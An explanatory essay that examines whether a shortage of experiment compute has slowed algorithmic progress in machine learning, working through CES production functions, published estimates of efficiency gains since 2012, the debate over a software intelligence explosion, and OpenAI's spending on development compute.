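# Has experiment compute held back progress in machine learning? The historical evidence

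## What it would mean for experiment compute to hold back progress

Experiment compute is the computing power that machine learning researchers use to test ideas. It doesn't include the computing power a company uses to train the model it releases or to serve customers. Researchers can seldom tell from theory whether a new design will work, so they test it by training models, and every test occupies expensive chips. Some economists and AI forecasters think that a shortage of compute for these tests limits how fast algorithms improve. Others see at most a weak limit in the historical data.

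Automation has made the question pressing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them. The systems are also taking over more of the research. Research labour could then multiply within months, while the supply of chips would still depend on factories, power and money. How much faster algorithms would improve depends on how far labour can substitute for experiments. Most of the evidence on that comes from the years since 2012, when the number of researchers and the compute available to them both grew quickly.

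### How researchers test an idea

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running a lot of text through the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Runs differ so much in size that people in the field compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Researchers with an idea for a better model test it on small models first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for a model with 23 billion active parameters, meaning those used to process any one piece of text. Before the full-size run, the developers train a "ladder" of smaller models, from about 300 million parameters to 6 billion. At each size, they measure how much compute every proposed change to the recipe saves, whether the change is to the design, the mixture of training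 data or the numerical format. Each trial is an ablation, meaning that it changes one part of the recipe and leaves the rest alone.

The developers use the ladder to see how an innovation's compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. This gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the innovation's benefit. If the old recipe needs two units of compute to reach a result that the new one reaches with one, the gain is 2. A gain that stays at 2 on every rung will probably hold at full size. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their gains grow with training compute. Such an innovation may look worthless on the lowest rung, which is one reason researchers cannot do everything with small models.

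If the training text grows in proportion to the model, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. By that rule of thumb, the 300-million rung takes roughly one six-thousandth of the compute of the 23-billion target, and the 6-billion rung about one fifteenth. A near-frontier experiment is one that uses a sizeable fraction, such as 1%, of the compute of the largest current training run. Much of the dispute is about whether researchers need experiments of that size or can get by with smaller ones.

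*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues for the value of small experiments. It reports that, with careful tuning, the regular curves relating a model's prediction error to its training compute extend down to tiny models, so a researcher can compare designs at that size and scale up the best one. It also warns that numerical extrapolation has statistical limits because small errors compound. The Beam developers faced a more practical problem. Their full-size run repeats some datasets many times, but a small model trained on the same pool of text would hardly repeat anything, so a test on it would miss the effect of repetition. They therefore shrank the pool for each smaller model until the number of passes through each source roughly matched the final run. Researchers can sometimes correct misleading small trials in this way by thinking harder, which is a modest substitution of labour for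 compute.

The final training run, at the top of the ladder, produces the model the company releases. It usually takes less than half of the compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a full account of the compute used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The project took 8.34 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), and final runs used 1.49 million of them. The other 82% was experiment compute: ablations, failed runs and searches for good training settings. Experiments took 68.5% of the hours in pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from raw text. They took 97.5% in the next stage, where the team tried many mixtures of selected data. Generating synthetic training data took another 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip. Development compute, which companies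 report as R&D compute, covers experiments, final runs, synthetic data and models that are never released.

A few large trials use most of the compute spent on experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Some 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of the compute. Training the final models took less than 4% of the compute, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Moshi was an unusually novel project, so these shares will not apply to a routine language model. Still, if compute were short, a team like this one could keep nearly all its small trials but would have to ration the large ones. Outsiders rarely see such logs. As Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) points out, published research shows only what worked and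 leaves out the night-time debugging.

All this testing produces algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better methods or better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that compute requirement. If a capability needs a third as much compute this year as last, efficiency has tripled.

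### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call compute a bottleneck may mean that more of it would help, that compute and researchers are complements, or that compute sets a hard limit. People often treat evidence that more compute would help as evidence that it sets a hard limit.

More compute would almost certainly help, so we should expect researchers to ask for more chips, companies to buy them, and a lab with more compute to move faster than an equally staffed lab with less. But companies also bid up the salaries of good researchers, so more labour would help too. A researcher's complaint about waiting for GPUs is evidence that an extra GPU has value, but it doesn't show what a thousand extra colleagues could do with the existing GPUs.

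Whether compute and labour are complements depends on how readily one can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. This sense of "complements" is narrower than the everyday one, because a better-equipped researcher gets more done even when σ is well above 1.

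If compute and researchers are complements (σ below 1), labs should spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper relative to wages. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. With σ at 0.7, a lab will use about five times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute will halve relative to its wage bill. With σ at 1, compute per researcher rises tenfold and the budget split stays the same. With σ at 1.5, compute per researcher rises about 32-fold and spending on compute triples relative to wages. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so labs' past budgets are evidence about σ, provided that raw compute is the right thing to count. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ from this relation, and their estimate is above or below 1 depending on what they count.

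A hard bottleneck is a limit that no amount of extra research labour can overcome while compute stays fixed. If such a limit has been binding, labs that added staff faster than compute should have gained almost nothing from the extra people, and progress should have followed compute however large the workforce. History is a poor test of this, because compute has hardly ever stood still, and a limit that rises every year may never bind. Fast past progress therefore rules out a limit that was already binding, but not a higher one that labs would reach only if labour grew a thousandfold on the same chips.

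### The formula and its ceilings

Economists usually put these claims into a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [αK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much compute matters at the starting point. Many sources write the exponent (σ − 1)/σ as ρ, so ρ = −0.4 corresponds to σ = 0.71, ρ = −0.2 to σ = 0.83, and ρ = 0 to σ = 1.

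The ceiling is the speed that the formula approaches as L grows without limit while K stays at 1. When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the ceiling is 2 raised to the power σ/(1−σ), which is about 6 times today's pace at σ = 0.71 and 32 times at σ = 0.83. The ceiling rises without bound as σ approaches 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, the equal-weight case of what economists call Cobb-Douglas. There is then no ceiling, but fixed compute still limits the gains from labour, since a hundred times the labour brings only ten times the speed.

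The same formula gives the speed-up for finite amounts of labour, again with compute fixed and equal weights:

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, a σ of 0.71 gives a speed-up of 2.4 and a σ of 1 gives 3.2, which is about a third higher. Measurements of past research effort and progress are rough, and an error of that size would not be unusual. An economist could therefore fit the same decade of growth with either value, even though a σ of 0.71 implies that more labour alone can speed up progress at most sixfold and a σ of 1 implies no ceiling.

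Equal weights are convenient, but they probably set the ceiling too high. Cunningham and colleagues show that in a lab that minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending, with a central value of about two thirds. Raising compute's weight from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 6 to about 2.8 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to about 7.6 at σ = 0.83. The weight also matters at σ = 1, where Ho and Whitfill find that fixed compute cuts the effective returns to automated research to a third, which takes all their estimates below the level at which progress would feed on itself. Showing that no hard bottleneck exists would therefore not show that progress could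 accelerate indefinitely on fixed hardware.

It is also unclear what K should measure. The formula treats its two inputs alike, so a low σ caps the gains from adding compute to a fixed staff as well as those from adding staff to fixed compute. Labs' compute has grown far faster than their staff. If K were raw compute and σ were 0.71, more chips should add little by now, unless compute was extremely scarce at the start. Yet companies keep buying them at enormous expense. The case for a low σ is therefore stronger if K measures something that has grown less than raw compute.

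Whitfill and Wu offer such a measure: the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. They divide experiment compute by the compute of the final training run, then multiply by a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. A lab with three times as much compute for experiments as for its final run can run three full-size experiments, or three hundred at 1% of full size. If the final run grows tenfold, experiment compute must also grow tenfold to keep the count the same. More efficient algorithms do not raise the count, because they benefit experiments and the final run equally. On this measure, a lab could have far more chips than it did ten years ago and still be able to run no more near-frontier experiments.

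### Where the dispute came from

The argument grew out of attempts to forecast a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, examined whether the returns to past software research were high enough to sustain such a loop in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Its model counted cognitive labour as the only input. The paper warned that the model would overstate the case for a self-sustaining loop if experiments also mattered, and noted that hardware and software had historically improved at similar rates.

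Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took up that warning in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They thought it more plausible that research needs both thought and experimental data, and that the two are somewhat complementary. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed the elasticity between capital and labour in US manufacturing, which Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014) had put at about 0.7. With a value like that, Erdil and Barnett wrote, a software-only acceleration would "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

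The borrowed number came from a working paper that Oberfield and Raval had already revised, if anything in the sceptics' favour. Their journal version (2021) gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970. With equal weights, that range implies ceilings between 2 and 5. But these estimates are for factories, and they combine substitution within each plant with shifts of production between plants that use more or less machinery. It is hard to say what would correspond to those shifts in a handful of AI labs.

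Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, replied to the objection in April 2025 with *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper reconstructs the sceptics' calculation, arrives at the ceiling of six, and then argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Nine days earlier, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth had listed fixed compute for experiments as one of two main obstacles to an explosion, alongside the months that each training run takes.

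Davidson's main historical argument is that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over ten years without algorithmic progress slowing. His other arguments don't depend on the history of AI. He points out that most estimates of σ cover only the first year or so after a change in inputs, and that longer-run estimates are higher. One explanation, which he takes from the economist Chad Jones, is that firms need time to invent methods suited to their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that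 progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

The point about range is the strongest of these, but it also applies to the ceiling of 32. If nobody has tested the formula across several orders of magnitude, nobody can safely use it to derive that ceiling either. Davidson's own range for σ, from 0.83 to 1, rests mostly on judgement. After talking to researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up below ten implausible and one below thirty doubtful, and he works back from there to σ. Someone who thinks a maximum of five is plausible can work back to the manufacturing figure just as easily, and Davidson grants that this is a viable position for a sceptic. He put the chance of an explosion despite the limit on compute at 10 to 40%, where an explosion means a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year and without new hardware.

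The two sides have since moved closer to agreeing on what they disagree about. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, called the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to frontier training runs. They are unsure whether it does, because small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but some extrapolations from very small scales already work. That same month, Cunningham and colleagues knew of one attempt to estimate how well labour replaces experiment compute, by Whitfill and Wu, and judged its findings inconclusive.

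## Growth in compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency since 2012

Since 2012, the compute and staff devoted to machine learning have both grown by orders of magnitude, and the training compute needed for a given result has kept falling. If a shortage of experiments had held researchers back, algorithmic progress should have slowed as experiments became scarcer. Some people who doubt that compute limits progress argue that this slowdown never happened. Their argument depends on how precisely anyone has measured the speed of progress.

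### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a target and see how much compute each new design needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute to match it, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

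The measured gain in algorithmic efficiency depends heavily on the target accuracy. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. Hernandez and Brown note that the measured gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped there. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) show that an easier or harder target could change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten. Instead of using a single target, they fitted an equation to published results in which accuracy depends on compute, data and year of publication. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months.

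Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. They assumed that each parameter and each word of data became more effective by a constant percentage every year, and fitted the modified equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved roughly every eight months.

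Newer estimates use broader measures of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 standard tests into one capability scale for 179 models. It measured how much capability rises with training compute within families of models that share a training recipe, and attributed the remaining growth to better algorithms and data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied the same reasoning to time horizons, which the evaluation group METR publishes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

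Aaron Scher returned to fixed targets in 2025 and tracked the least compute that had so far reached each of several capability levels. Anson Ho surveyed this work for Epoch AI in February 2026 and added a personal best guess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates. The main one tracks the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on graduate-level science questions, and the other three concern training.

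The table converts all the results to one unit, the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year.

| Estimate | Subject | Method | Factor per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | Fixed target | 1.7 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, from 2012 | Fitted equation | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text, 2012–2023 | Fitted equation | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
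| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models to 2025 | Capability scale and compute | 6 | 1 to 50, across model families |
| Scher (2025) | Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed targets | 16 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Language models, 2019–2025 | Time horizon and compute | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | All training, recent years | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |
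| Tadepalli | Mostly running costs | Pooled estimates | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The ranges for Scher and for Ho's best guess are 80% intervals that rest on judgement. The range from the 2025 capability scale is wide because the estimate is a factor of 4, 5 or 20, depending on which of three generations of Meta's Llama models is used to relate compute to capability. Estimates based on fixed targets can be badly wrong when few models reach the target. GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that a line through those two points implies a factor of 5 to the power of 12, or about 240 million, a year.

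The table's estimates rise from less than twofold a year to perhaps tenfold, but progress may not have sped up that much. The earlier estimates are for images and the later ones for text, and the later ones include some of the gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Progress in language may have been faster all along. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 translation model needed 61 times less compute than one from three years earlier, an improvement of nearly fourfold a year.

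Another weakness of these methods is that they count any improvement not explained by growth in training compute as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot attribute to more labour or capital. Mistakes in measuring compute therefore show up as progress. When a small model learns from a large model's outputs, for instance, analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like a better algorithm. The methods also assume that each gain is equally large at every scale, which is untrue of many gains.

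Tadepalli finds that the published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and uses a simulation with six uncertain inputs to calculate how much this matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together.

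### Would a slowdown show up in the data?

The image-recognition trend consists of only six records, which OpenAI lists with their dates. Whether efficiency growth sped up or slowed down depends on where we split the series. If we split it at MobileNet, from April 2017, efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year before the split and 1.9-fold a year after it, which is a modest speed-up. If we split it at the next record, eleven weeks later, efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year before the split and 1.5-fold a year after it.

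Ho and colleagues (2024) tested whether the rate of progress had changed by refitting their equation with one rate before a cutoff year and another after it, trying each cutoff from 2016 to 2020. The central estimate of the rate was higher after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they describe the test as statistically underpowered.

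Such a test could easily have missed a slowdown by half. A slowdown of that size partway through the decade would have raised the halving time for compute from 8 months to 16. The interval for the whole period already runs from about 5 to 14 months, and each half of the data must give a wider one. Ho and colleagues also had little data from before 2017. When they fitted only the 127 models that were not transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, the interval was so wide that it included algorithms getting worse. The test would probably have detected a near-halt, because the central estimates after the cutoffs all showed faster progress, which would be unlikely if progress had nearly stopped.

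The later studies cover too few years to compare one end of the decade with the other. A smooth trend may also come partly from the method, since the fitted equations assume constant growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that progress came in bursts, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. The 2024 equation also assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date. According to Ho's survey, Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

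The record indicates that algorithms kept improving quickly throughout the period, probably by a factor of two or more a year in language modeling. We can't determine from it whether the pace in 2022 was half or double that of 2014.

### How fast compute and staff grew

The growth in compute is much clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it at about fourfold a year over the last decade. AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The largest runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, about 200 million times as much.

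Staff numbers grew more slowly, and the estimates conflict. Tadepalli cites estimates that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year and that headcount across AI labs has grown 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI. Over five years, a hundred employees would become about 6,400 at the higher OpenAI rate and about 1,050 at the lower one.

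Because research staff and experiment compute grew together, the same history fits opposite theories of what drives progress. Epoch AI's early work on the returns to software research counted only researchers as an input, while Whitfill and colleagues count only experiment compute. In their model, algorithms improve faster when labs have more compute for experiments and slower as ideas become harder to find. They estimate that OpenAI's development compute grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at almost the same rate as the time horizons of its models. The model accounts for both trends without including researchers.

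Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute is the bottleneck because this was plausible and made the mathematics simpler. They don't claim to have shown it, and they point out that the assumption rules out a software-only explosion from the start. In a version of their model where staff also matter, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the original. Adding staff changes little because their numbers grow much more slowly than compute.

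The model's prediction depends heavily on whether research input is measured by staff or by compute. Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff and finds that each doubling of cumulative research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. In the model, a self-sustaining explosion requires efficiency to at least double each time, and the range of tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough. If we divide instead by the growth of compute, which was fourfold a year, efficiency rose only about 1.6 times per doubling, which is too little for an explosion.

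### Davidson's argument from near-frontier experiments

Tom Davidson's Forethought paper uses the long-run record to argue that near-frontier experiments have not been the bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Davidson says that over ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. Near-frontier experiments need more compute as the largest runs grow, so the world could run fewer and fewer of them. Davidson argues that this would have slowed algorithmic progress if such experiments had been the bottleneck, but he sees no slowdown.

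The strength of this evidence depends on how far the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, and Davidson gives no figure for that. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fourfold a year and the world's AI compute grew 3.5-fold, the number fell by a factor of about 4 over the decade. If the world's AI compute grew threefold a year instead, the number fell by a factor of about 18.

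Research labour was growing at the same time and could have made up for some of the loss, even if the two inputs are strong complements. If σ is 0.71, the inputs had equal weights at the start of the decade, and research labour grew tenfold after allowing for duplicated effort, a fourfold fall in experiments would slow research by only about 15%. The halving time for compute would rise from 8 months to about 9.5, a change that none of the estimates could detect. An 18-fold fall would cut the pace to less than a quarter and lengthen the halving time to nearly three years, which Ho and colleagues would probably have noticed. The argument therefore counts against a low σ only if experiments became very much scarcer.

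It can also fail for an individual company. A lab that scales its budgets for experiments and final runs together, say from $1 million each to $100 million each, can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Because the leading labs take a growing share of the world's chips, they can do this even while the number of such experiments worldwide falls. The worldwide number may also be the wrong measure, because labs that keep their results secret repeat one another's experiments. A few well-equipped labs could therefore learn as much as a larger number of poorly equipped ones.

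In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson doubted that the largest training runs had used a constant share of labs' compute. Davidson guessed that they used far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute in 2015 and that this was no longer true by 2025, but was not confident and allowed that the share might not have changed. Only the labs' own accounts could settle the question, and hardly any exist for the early years.

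### The formula applied to 2012

A critic in the same discussion made an argument that does not depend on the number of near-frontier experiments. The critic said that since AlexNet, the compute available for experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude, while the labour devoted to frontier AI research had grown by three or perhaps four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, or compute must have been one at the start.

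A short calculation shows how severe. Set today's compute and labour to 1, with equal weights and σ = 0.71, so that the exponent ρ is −0.4. In 2012, compute K was then 10^−8 and labour L was 10^−3. The two terms in the formula are

K^−0.4 = 10^3.2 ≈ 1,585 and L^−0.4 = 10^1.2 ≈ 16.

The pace of research is their average raised to the power −2.5. An unlimited supply of researchers would shrink the labour term from 16 to zero and leave the compute term alone, so the most that extra staff could have achieved is

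(1,601 / 1,585)^2.5 ≈ 1.025.

By this formula, unlimited staff in 2012 would have sped up research by about 2.5%, while ten times the compute would have sped it up 9.6-fold. If labour has grown by four orders of magnitude instead of three, the gain from unlimited staff rises to about 6%. At σ = 0.83 it is 61%, which is still a small gain from unlimited staff.

The 2.5% is hard to believe because many of the later improvements would have run on 2012 hardware. Hernandez and Brown attribute their 44-fold gain partly to batch normalization and residual connections, two changes to network structure that make training easier. Every record-setting design in their series reaches AlexNet's accuracy with less compute than AlexNet used, so any lab that could train AlexNet could have trained them. Ho and colleagues mention that in 2022 Andrej Karpathy applied modern training techniques to a handwriting-recognition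 network from 1989 and cut its error rate by 60% without changing its size. A large group of gifted researchers in 2012 would surely have found some of these techniques sooner.

A defender of the low σ can answer that this argument relies on hindsight. Training the finished design takes little compute, but finding it may have taken many failed trials, some of them on bigger computers. Hernandez and Brown list automated architecture search among the sources of their gain, and OpenAI acknowledges that such searches widen the gap between the compute used in the final run and the total used in development. Compute may have been the main limit in 2012, but 2.5% is defensible only if extra people could have done almost nothing to choose better trials.

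Giving compute and labour equal weight in 2012 instead of today also produces an implausible result, because unlimited compute today would then speed up research by only 2.5%. Companies evidently expect more than that, since they spend billions of dollars on experiments. With σ at 0.71 and the two inputs growing at such different rates, both can matter only for a limited number of years, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were in those years now. The results are less implausible over shorter periods. By the same formula, unlimited labour could have sped up research 2.3-fold three years ago, when there was perhaps a hundredth of today's compute and a tenth of the staff, which is low but not absurd.

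#### Did prices change enough to explain it?

One reply is that relative prices have also changed by orders of magnitude. We can't infer anything about σ from the growth in compute per researcher without comparing it with that change.

The comparison does not support a σ of 0.71, at least for raw compute. According to *From AGI to ASI*, compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, compute would have become about 200 times cheaper from 2012 to 2025. If researchers' pay also rose tenfold, compute became 2,000 times cheaper relative to labour. But compute per researcher rose about 100,000-fold, and at σ = 0.71 labs would buy that much only if its relative price had fallen ten-million-fold. These numbers are crude. If labour grew by four orders of magnitude, the gap would be smaller, but the required price fall would still be more than a hundred times the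 estimated one. Whitfill and Wu's regression tests the same relation with data from individual companies.

#### Near-frontier experiments as the input

Defenders of a low σ have a stronger argument if they count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Experiment compute and the largest training runs have both grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, so their ratio, which determines how many near-frontier experiments are possible, may have stayed the same or changed by a modest factor. Under this measure, a calculation based on an enormous change in one input no longer applies.

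Davidson replied in the discussion that the critic's argument was persuasive if the input is raw compute, in which case σ must be above 0.83, but seemed weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments. Davidson roughly estimated that research labour grew 100-fold in a decade, or about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and the lower average quality of a larger workforce. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant and σ = 0.71, unlimited staff ten years ago would have sped up research 23-fold and unlimited experiments 2.3-fold, so both inputs mattered then, as they do now.

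This result depends on the discount for duplicated and weaker work. If we count labour at its full thousandfold growth since 2012, the formula implies that unlimited near-frontier experiments in 2012 would have sped up research by only 17%. That would mean researchers of the AlexNet era had little use for more compute, which is about as implausible as their having little use for more colleagues.

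The critic also imagined a lab with OpenAI's compute whose staff think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The critic expects this lab to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, a lab with much faster and better staff than OpenAI should gain a similar amount, unless the returns to ability happen to run out at the level of OpenAI's staff. With σ at 0.71, the formula gives a fourfold loss from a tenfold cut in labour and a 2.4-fold gain from a tenfold increase.

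Davidson answered that this is not quite a coincidence. Today's labs bid for both chips and researchers, which suggests that neither input is yet a hard limit. The slow lab would have more compute than it could use and would not seek more. But Davidson then doubted this answer, because even slow researchers could use spare compute to run every test at full size or search through designs automatically. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against a low σ for near-frontier experiments, though not a decisive one.

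The sceptics could also drop the formula's assumption that compute and labour limit research in the same way. Perhaps more compute always speeds up research, while more labour can speed it up only up to some multiple, however much compute there is. That would explain why labs keep buying chips and why 2012 looks so strange in the standard formula. It would also mean that we can learn almost nothing about the limit on labour from the past growth of compute.

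### What happened in 2025

For most of the period, compute for the largest training runs and compute for experiments rose together, but they briefly diverged at OpenAI in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5, released in August, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released in February. Yet OpenAI's spending on development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, which would buy about 2.7 times as much compute if hardware improved at its usual rate. OpenAI could therefore run more experiments at any given fraction of the compute used in its largest final training run.

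If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, OpenAI's research should have sped up in 2025. With equal weights and a fixed staff, a 2.7-fold increase in experiments speeds up research by a factor of 1.57 at σ = 0.71 and 1.64 at σ = 1. Even a perfect measurement of the speed-up would hardly distinguish between these two values of σ, but it could show whether the number of near-frontier experiments matters at all.

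Progress in capabilities seems to have sped up, but in 2023 or 2024 rather than in 2025. Ho and colleagues (2025) find that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for declaring an acceleration. On artificial data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons also suggest a speed-up. According to the figures Tadepalli cites, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 on.

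OpenAI's rate of progress up to GPT-5 depends on which earlier model is the starting point. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, scores 2.09. The best models normally take about a year to improve by that much. But OpenAI had already released a more capable model than GPT-4.5 in December 2024, o1, which scores 2.28. The gain from o1 to GPT-5 was 0.37 in eight months, or 0.55 a year, which is the average rate for the best models over the whole period.

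The difference between the two comparisons comes mostly from reasoning. Both o1 and GPT-5 reason at length before answering, while GPT-4.5 does not. Epoch AI estimates that the training methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. Under the relation between compute and capability that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times its training compute to match GPT-5. A large part of that gain therefore probably comes from one innovation made before the extra compute of 2025 became available.

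Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is a shift to compute used at inference. The new methods were also easy to scale up. Developers had been using about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so they could triple post-training compute while adding little to the total. Rapid progress from such a low starting point is weak evidence of what more experiments would normally achieve. OpenAI's staff was also growing throughout, which would have sped up progress anyway.

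OpenAI's reason for choosing a smaller final run further complicates the comparison. Epoch AI thinks that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments, while competitors were pressing the company. If that is right, OpenAI gained its extra near-frontier experiments partly by making the frontier model smaller. A shortage of experiment compute would then have affected which model the company built, even though benchmark progress did not slow.

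## What AI companies have spent on experiments

When OpenAI chose a smaller final training run in 2025, it was partly deciding how to divide its budget. Such decisions show how much labs value another experiment, but companies rarely publish them. Outsiders have estimated most of the spending figures from press reports, stock-market filings and guesses about individual models.

### OpenAI's bill for 2024

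Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024. The final training runs of the models it released took about a tenth of that. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, so the experiments alone cost at most that much.

The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years' accounts. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added the two together to get $5 billion. The documents date from September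 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections.

The guess about amortisation matters little. With no adjustment, the total would be $4 billion, and final runs would account for 12% of it. With a three-year period, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would account for 8%.

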